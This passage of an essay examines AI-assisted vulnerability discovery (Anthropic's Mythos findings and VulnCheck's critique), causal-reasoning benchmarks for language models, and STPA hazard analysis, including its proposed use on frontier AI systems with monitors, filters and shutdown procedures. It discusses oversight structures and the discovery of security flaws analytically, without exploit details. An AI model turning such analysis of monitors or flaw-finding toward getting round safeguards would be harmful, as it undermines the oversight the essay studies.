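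VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This is misleading because outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and had fixed 12% of them by Anthropic's count, or 4% by VulnCheck's. By either count, most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported may still be in the software.

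The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined. VulnCheck asks how this rate could have risen while the number of findings marked as duplicates grew from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly answers this question, because its definition of the rate counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that it listed twice, whereas VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November because it had listed some flaws twice.

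A real flaw may also be less serious than the model estimates. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. In a larger review, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

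Anthropic offers a free scanner that sends its findings straight to maintainers, with no outside review. VulnCheck looked at the results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports. They rejected 19 of those (76%) as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. The 94.2% rate covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that much of the reports' quality depends on human reviewers, who are in short supply, though curl is only one project.

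*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not replied by publication to *Infosecurity Magazine*'s request for comment on the criticism. In October, the company had already acknowledged that its human capacity for checking findings was the bottleneck.

Anthropic also claims that partners with early access to its Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of those partners, so outsiders can't check it as they can individual ledger entries. Fixes by a program's own developers are better evidence. The Indian Express reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

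### New flaws of familiar kinds

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, which is a good reason to test it on undiscovered flaws. But nearly all the flaws it found belong to well-known types. About two thirds of the CVE entries that Anthropic lists on its dashboard are memory errors. Most of the others are also familiar, such as logins that an attacker can bypass and web forms that pass commands to a database. The team deliberately looked for memory errors, so the list may understate what the model can find. Still, programmers have known for decades that these types of mistake are dangerous, and the model needed no new idea of harm to recognise them.

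These latent flaws were new in where they occurred and sometimes in how several mistakes combined. The OpenBSD flaw involved a missing check, an unsafe step and an arithmetic overflow, and no one had noticed that together they could crash the machine. Searching for such flaws is useful even if it never finds a new type, because attackers can do plenty of damage with known types.

Systems other than Mythos Preview could also recognise such flaws. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that the security company AISLE used eight openly available models, one of them very small, to reproduce Mythos Preview's discovery of a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE already knew that the flaw existed, and confirming a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. The stronger evidence is that, according to VulnCheck, AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic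 reported it.

### Why only two have been exploited

VulnCheck knows of only two flaws, out of the 442 catalogued, that have been used in attacks, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the fixes may have prevented attacks, as intensive care probably prevented deaths among the pneumonia patients with asthma. There are too few attacks to show which explanation is right. The count may also be incomplete, since victims don't notice every attack and many of the flaws became public only recently.

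The flaws themselves provide some evidence of how dangerous they were. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working attack on the FFmpeg flaw. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption program, was much more worrying because it would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. We can tell from what the code did that this flaw was dangerous, even if nobody ever used it in an attack.

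Computers still without a fix after its release could provide more evidence. Unit 42 estimates that organisations take an average of 55 days to install one. If attackers often attacked these computers, the fix was probably protecting the others, but if they rarely did, the flaw was probably of little use to them. But this comparison would tend to exaggerate how dangerous the flaw had been while it was secret, because a published fix also shows attackers where to look.

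A fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same flaws. For this reason, the company will shorten its public disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with reports sent in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

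How much a search for flaws protects a program depends on how many of the same flaws attackers would have found. Suppose defenders find and fix 100 flaws, and attackers would also have found 100. If 50 of them are the same, the fixes remove half of what the attackers would have found, but if only one is the same, the attackers still have 99 flaws to use. Attackers don't publish what they find, so defenders have to estimate the overlap from how often different defenders find the same flaws.

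## Using language models to reason about causes and list hazards

Language models can find flaws in software partly because programmers have written for decades about how such flaws arise. People have also written about how fires spread, which drugs react badly together and why bridges fall. A model trained on this text may therefore contain information about a danger that doesn't appear in any table of past outcomes.

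The invented hospital sends every asthma patient to intensive care, so its records cannot show how these patients would fare on an ordinary ward. A medical textbook would at least explain that asthma narrows the airways and that pneumonia makes it even harder to get enough oxygen. Text also reports the results of experiments, including interventions that nobody in the hospital has tried. Some text contains warnings, such as the memos engineers wrote about eroded seals on the space shuttle while every shuttle was still returning safely.

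Text has gaps too. A reader might infer from a textbook that the ward is dangerous for asthma patients, but not whether 15% or 40% of them would die there. People also write false things, and they write little about dangers that seem too obvious or too unlikely to mention.

### Do language models only repeat causal statements?

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT models answered causal questions well. A survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, says the models outperformed earlier methods on counterfactual questions, but that the test was fairly easy. A typical question gave one premise and asked what would have happened without it. For example, everyday knowledge is enough to say what would have happened if a woman had left a window shut instead of opening it and letting in the rain.

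Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models succeed on causal questions by repeating causal statements from their training text. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A researcher could infer this from measurements taken in many places, given suitable assumptions, but a language model can get the same answer from an encyclopedia article.

Zečević and colleagues say that a language model learns correlations between causal facts. In the training text, questions about whether altitude affects temperature tend to come with the answer "yes", and a model trained to predict the next word learns this association like any other. The model can therefore answer causal questions without contradicting the causal hierarchy theorem, because the people who wrote the text have already added the causal assumptions that observations alone lack. On this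 view, a model will tend to be wrong about causes where its training text is wrong, and unreliable where the text doesn't cover the subject. From their own experiments, they concluded that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts from their training text.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zečević and colleagues accept that a model counts as causal for a given question if it can supply the right fact, however it learned it. For a threat that has never caused harm, how much the dispute matters depends on what people have written about the threat. If someone has described the mechanism, as with asthma and pneumonia, the model may only need to repeat the description. If two familiar mechanisms combine in a way that nobody has written about, the model has to infer the result. If nobody knows the mechanism, the model has little relevant text to start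 from.

In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) wrote that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts from many fields. They thought models could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily or support high-stakes decisions that need precision.

### A question that memory gets wrong

To find out whether a model infers or repeats, a benchmark has to ask questions for which the two give different answers. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes one such benchmark, CLadder, which uses stories that agree with common sense, stories that contradict it and stories that make no sense. This invented question contradicts common sense:

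> Half of the people in crashes are on motorways and half are in towns. On motorways, 10% of people wearing a seat belt die, compared with 8% of people not wearing one. In towns, the figures are 2% and 1%. Nine in ten people wearing seat belts are in towns, and nine in ten people not wearing them are on motorways. Only the type of road affects both who wears a seat belt and who dies. Would fewer people die if everyone wore a seat belt?

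In this story the right answer is no, because back-door adjustment gives a death rate of 6% with seat belts and 4.5% without. Anyone relying on memory would answer yes, and so would anyone who compared the two groups directly, because 2.8% of people with seat belts die, against 7.3% of those without. Replacing "seat belt" and "die" with made-up words would produce the nonsensical version, which can't be answered from memory.

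Early models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA did about as well on CLadder as random guessing. Models trained to follow instructions did better, and did best when prompted to work through the causal steps. Even then, they were less accurate on questions about interventions than on questions about association, and least accurate on counterfactuals.

Many other benchmarks do not separate memory from inference. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) collected 39 datasets and tasks and found that a significant proportion of them in effect tested whether a model could act as a "causal parrot", repeating causal claims from its training data without reasoning about them.

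CLadder's puzzles are also limited because the question supplies the causal structure and the numbers, which are the hardest things to get for a real threat. Richens and Everitt infer that an agent has a causal model when it succeeds under every permitted change, and a high CLadder score would fall far short of that.

### Three questions about the same passage

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested whether models could reason from a short passage. Each of their 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level of causal reasoning. In their illustration, a patient has a blocked heart artery that nobody treats for four hours:

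- Discovery: what caused the shortage of blood to the heart?
- Intervention: what would happen if doctors performed a procedure that opens the artery?
- Counterfactual: would less heart muscle have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first examination?

A model with medical knowledge could answer these without the passage. To prevent this in the actual test, the team asked three language models about each cause and effect without showing them the passage, and kept only the pairs for which all three reported no general causal link. The illustration would probably have failed this check. These are some of the scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

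| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

"Discovery" here means finding a cause that the passage states or implies, which is closer to reading comprehension than to finding one in data. That may be why the small model did almost as well as the large ones. The models did much worse than people on the other two levels. Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat, raising Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

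The types of mistake also differed. When Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong cause, it often picked a true but irrelevant detail, such as the street a car was on when its brakes failed. On counterfactual questions, about half its wrong choices contained information that the passage did not support. Li and colleagues regard this as a lack of faithfulness to the text, which would be a problem for a doctor who wants a summary of a patient's notes. But someone looking for unrecorded dangers may want a model to add what it has learned elsewhere, and METER marks such answers as wrong even if they are true.

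The passages also come from existing collections based largely on Wikipedia and news, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so the scores may not carry over to accident reports or clinical records. The scores also do not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### Planning and running experiments

METER gives the model its evidence, but people investigating a danger with no record of harm have to decide what evidence to collect. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan a study. It drew on 744 published studies of policies such as tax cuts, and gave each model the policy, its setting and the aim of the research. The model had to choose a method, the groups to compare, the variables to measure and the assumptions to make. An automatic grader compared its plan with the published one and scored it from 0 to 1.

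The main test used only the 74 studies published in 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had memorised them. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.578. Dividing the work among several specialised agents, including a critic, raised the score to 0.665.

GPT-5.1 scored only 49.3% on choosing the method. Always choosing difference-in-differences would have been right in 57% of cases, because 42 of the 74 studies used it. That method compares the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. However, several methods can suit the same policy, so a plan that differs from the published one may still be sound. Like METER, the test predates the strongest models of late 2026.

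In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let models run the experiments themselves. In the harder of their two tests, an invented production system, such as a greenhouse, has started to produce less. The model can measure 26 signals and change about 25 controls, and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random. Extra water might do nothing for the plants, for example, so general knowledge about greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

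The score compares the recommended fix with the best available one:

benefit = (output with the recommended fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

A fix passes if the benefit is at least 0.9. For example, if the greenhouse produces 60 tonnes now and could produce 100, the fix must raise output to at least 96. The model must also explain, with few mistakes, how the controls act and which correlations were misleading.

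GPT-6 Astra passed on both counts in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, which anyone can download, each passed in under 4%. Small differences between models mean little, because there were only 54 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol's score varied across its three runs (43%, 22% and 31%). Astra and Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, so these results are much more current than those of the other two benchmarks.

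The two GPT-6 models tested the controls that mattered and changed them in the right direction in about 90% of cases. But they tried a working fix in only about half, mostly because they had the wrong dose or had left out a second control. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. The results were just as poor when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, like the drug in the invented hospital that saved resistant patients and killed the rest.

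A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and tested them found a working fix in 51% of cases, nearly matching the best model, Astra, at 53%. The comparison slightly favours the script because it kept all its data in memory, while each model had to rely on its latest result, its own notes and any code it ran on the stored data. When the team gave Astra the full history of its investigation, it passed on both counts in 56% of cases, up from 41%.

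Models did much better in the other ACED test, which gave them the causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% right, although it had fixed almost none of the failing systems. Much of the difficulty seems to be working out which question to ask.

### Working out the questions before an accident

Safety engineers have methods for producing such questions before anything goes wrong. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It assumes that an accident can happen even if no part of a system fails, because working parts can interact in an unsafe way. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps, which are roughly these:

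1. List the losses to avoid, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the unsafe control actions, which are the ways in which giving it, or not giving it, could lead to a hazard.
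4. For each unsafe control action, work out the scenarios that could cause it.

For example, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped with her beneath it. It then began to pull over, a standard precaution for clearing the road after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, and it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

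Before the crash, an analyst could have started with the loss "someone is killed or injured" and the hazard "the car moves while a person is under it". The control structure would show the driving software sending commands to the motor, brakes and steering, and receiving information from the sensors and the collision detector. It would also include the staff who could assist the cars remotely. One of the software's decisions is to pull over after a collision, and STPA considers four ways in which that could be unsafe:

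| Type of unsafe action | Example for "pull over after a collision" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in a fast lane after a minor bump, and a lorry hits it |
| Given when it should not be | The car pulls over with a person beneath it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car pulls over before it has checked for people nearby |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car stops halfway and blocks a second lane |

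The analyst would then ask what could make the car pull over with a person beneath it. The sensors might not cover the space under the car. The collision detector might mistake a frontal impact for a side one. The software might stop tracking a pedestrian once she was out of view and treat the road as clear. A remote assistant might notice her but have no way to stop the car in time.

These scenarios suggest a rule that the car must stay still after a collision until the software or a person has accounted for everyone nearby. The first row of the table shows why "never move after a crash" would be a poor rule. The analyst could have worked this out without any record of a similar crash, because the flaw was already in how the car decided to pull over.

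### Giving the analysis to a language model

STPA takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei et al. calculate that even a system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Several teams have therefore tried using language models to list them. In two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei et al. cite, about half of the outputs or fewer were correct, and another study found the results unreliable without human intervention.

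Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure together with the losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe actions or scenarios at a time. An engineer reviews the suggestions and discards the wrong ones. The team reports high accuracy, but they tested the method on a case study from the STPA Handbook, the standard guide to the method, which may well have been in GPT-4o's training text. Counting the suggestions an engineer accepts also does not account for hazards the model missed. The team doubts that language models can judge matters such as how severe a hazard is.

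Wrong suggestions may be hard to avoid. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT models often claimed a causal link between unrelated events. This may be because people write that one thing led to another more often than they write that two things were unrelated. An invented link in a hazard list wastes an engineer's time, but that is usually better than missing a danger, unless the list has so many invented links that the engineer stops reading carefully.

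Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, designed a tool to stop a language model from skipping possible unsafe actions. Ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why the combination does not apply. With this tool, a model analysing the Cruise taxi could not have skipped the second row of the table. However, the list covers only the controllers and commands in the control structure, which the model also draws up. If the model left out the command to pull over, the software would create no slots for it.

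The team also tried to measure coverage by writing 29 principles for tools of this kind and searching the tool's analysis of its own design for wording that matched each one. A pair of Claude models covered 26 principles, and a weaker pair covered 15. The reasoning around a match may still be poor. When a language model judged coverage instead, its agreement with the word search was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An early run seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when the team repeated the run under fixed settings.

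Some researchers want to use STPA on the most advanced AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but no systematic way to identify hazards. STPA would treat a model as one part of a larger system that includes filters, monitors, staff and emergency procedures. For instance, it could be unsafe for staff to shut down a service too late, even if the monitor that raised the alarm had worked perfectly. Mylius worked through one example and found causes that he thinks a less structured analysis might miss. He also expects the fixed procedure to let language models do more of the analysis.

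One worked example is modest evidence. The control structure may also be harder to draw for AI than for a car, because engineers know what a brake can do, while developers often discover what a new model can do only after building it.

### Why completeness is so hard to score

A complete test of a hazard list would measure this:

share found = real hazards on the list / all real hazards

Engineers can estimate how many of the hazards a model lists are real by checking each one, but nobody knows how many hazards there are in total. A common substitute for that total is a list written by experts. The model then gets no credit for a hazard that the experts overlooked, and nobody notices a hazard that both the model and the experts overlooked.

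Another substitute is to compare independent lists. Suppose two analysts each find 40 hazards, and 20 are on both lists. Each has found half of the other's hazards, so each has probably found about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 80 (40 × 40 ÷ 20). Together they have listed 60, so about 20 are still missing. But language models trained on similar text are likely to overlook the same hazards. If two models' lists of 40 had 36 hazards in common, the estimate would be only about 44, even if the true number was 80.

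Differences in wording cause the opposite error. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared lists from different models by name, the lists seemed to disagree completely because the models used different names for the same controllers. If a program recognised only 10 of the 20 shared hazards in the example, the estimated total would double to 160.

Open-ended questions are difficult to grade for similar reasons. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into causal steps, checked them and marked the answer against a list of points it should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6%. But the check on the steps covers only whether the answer clearly expresses each link, so a coherent story about a false mechanism could pass. The list of points, like a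 list of hazards, contains only what its writers thought of. GPT-5.5 might also have benefited from being graded by a model from the same company.

A stronger test would be whether a method can find a real accident without knowing about it. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the engineers made this judgement after the incidents, and hindsight can affect which parts of a system an analyst puts in the diagram and which scenarios seem worth pursuing. Because of the crash, the analysis of the Cruise taxi concentrated on pulling over. In 2022, before the crash, the same row might have been one of hundreds, and it would have protected people only if someone had thought it serious enough to act on.

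Language models add another problem, because their training data may already describe the hazard. Any model trained on text from after October 2023 has probably processed news reports about the Cruise crash. If the model warns that a robotaxi might pull over with someone beneath the car, it may only be repeating those reports. Removing the company's name from the question would not help much, because the sequence of events is distinctive.

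Researchers can instead test a model on accidents that happened after its training data ends, much as Shi and colleagues used recent studies. However, there may be few suitable accidents, and people may have published warnings about them beforehand. ACED avoids the problem by assigning causal roles at random, but a model then gains nothing from knowing how greenhouses or taxis work, and a hazard analyst needs that kind of knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems in which such knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer.

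Engineers could also write the list before a system goes into service and compare it with the accidents that follow. This would take years, and it would work only if nobody acted on the list. Suppose engineers removed all 50 hazards on a list, each of which would have caused an accident. If two accidents then happened from other causes, the list would appear to have predicted none of the accidents, although acting on it had prevented 50.
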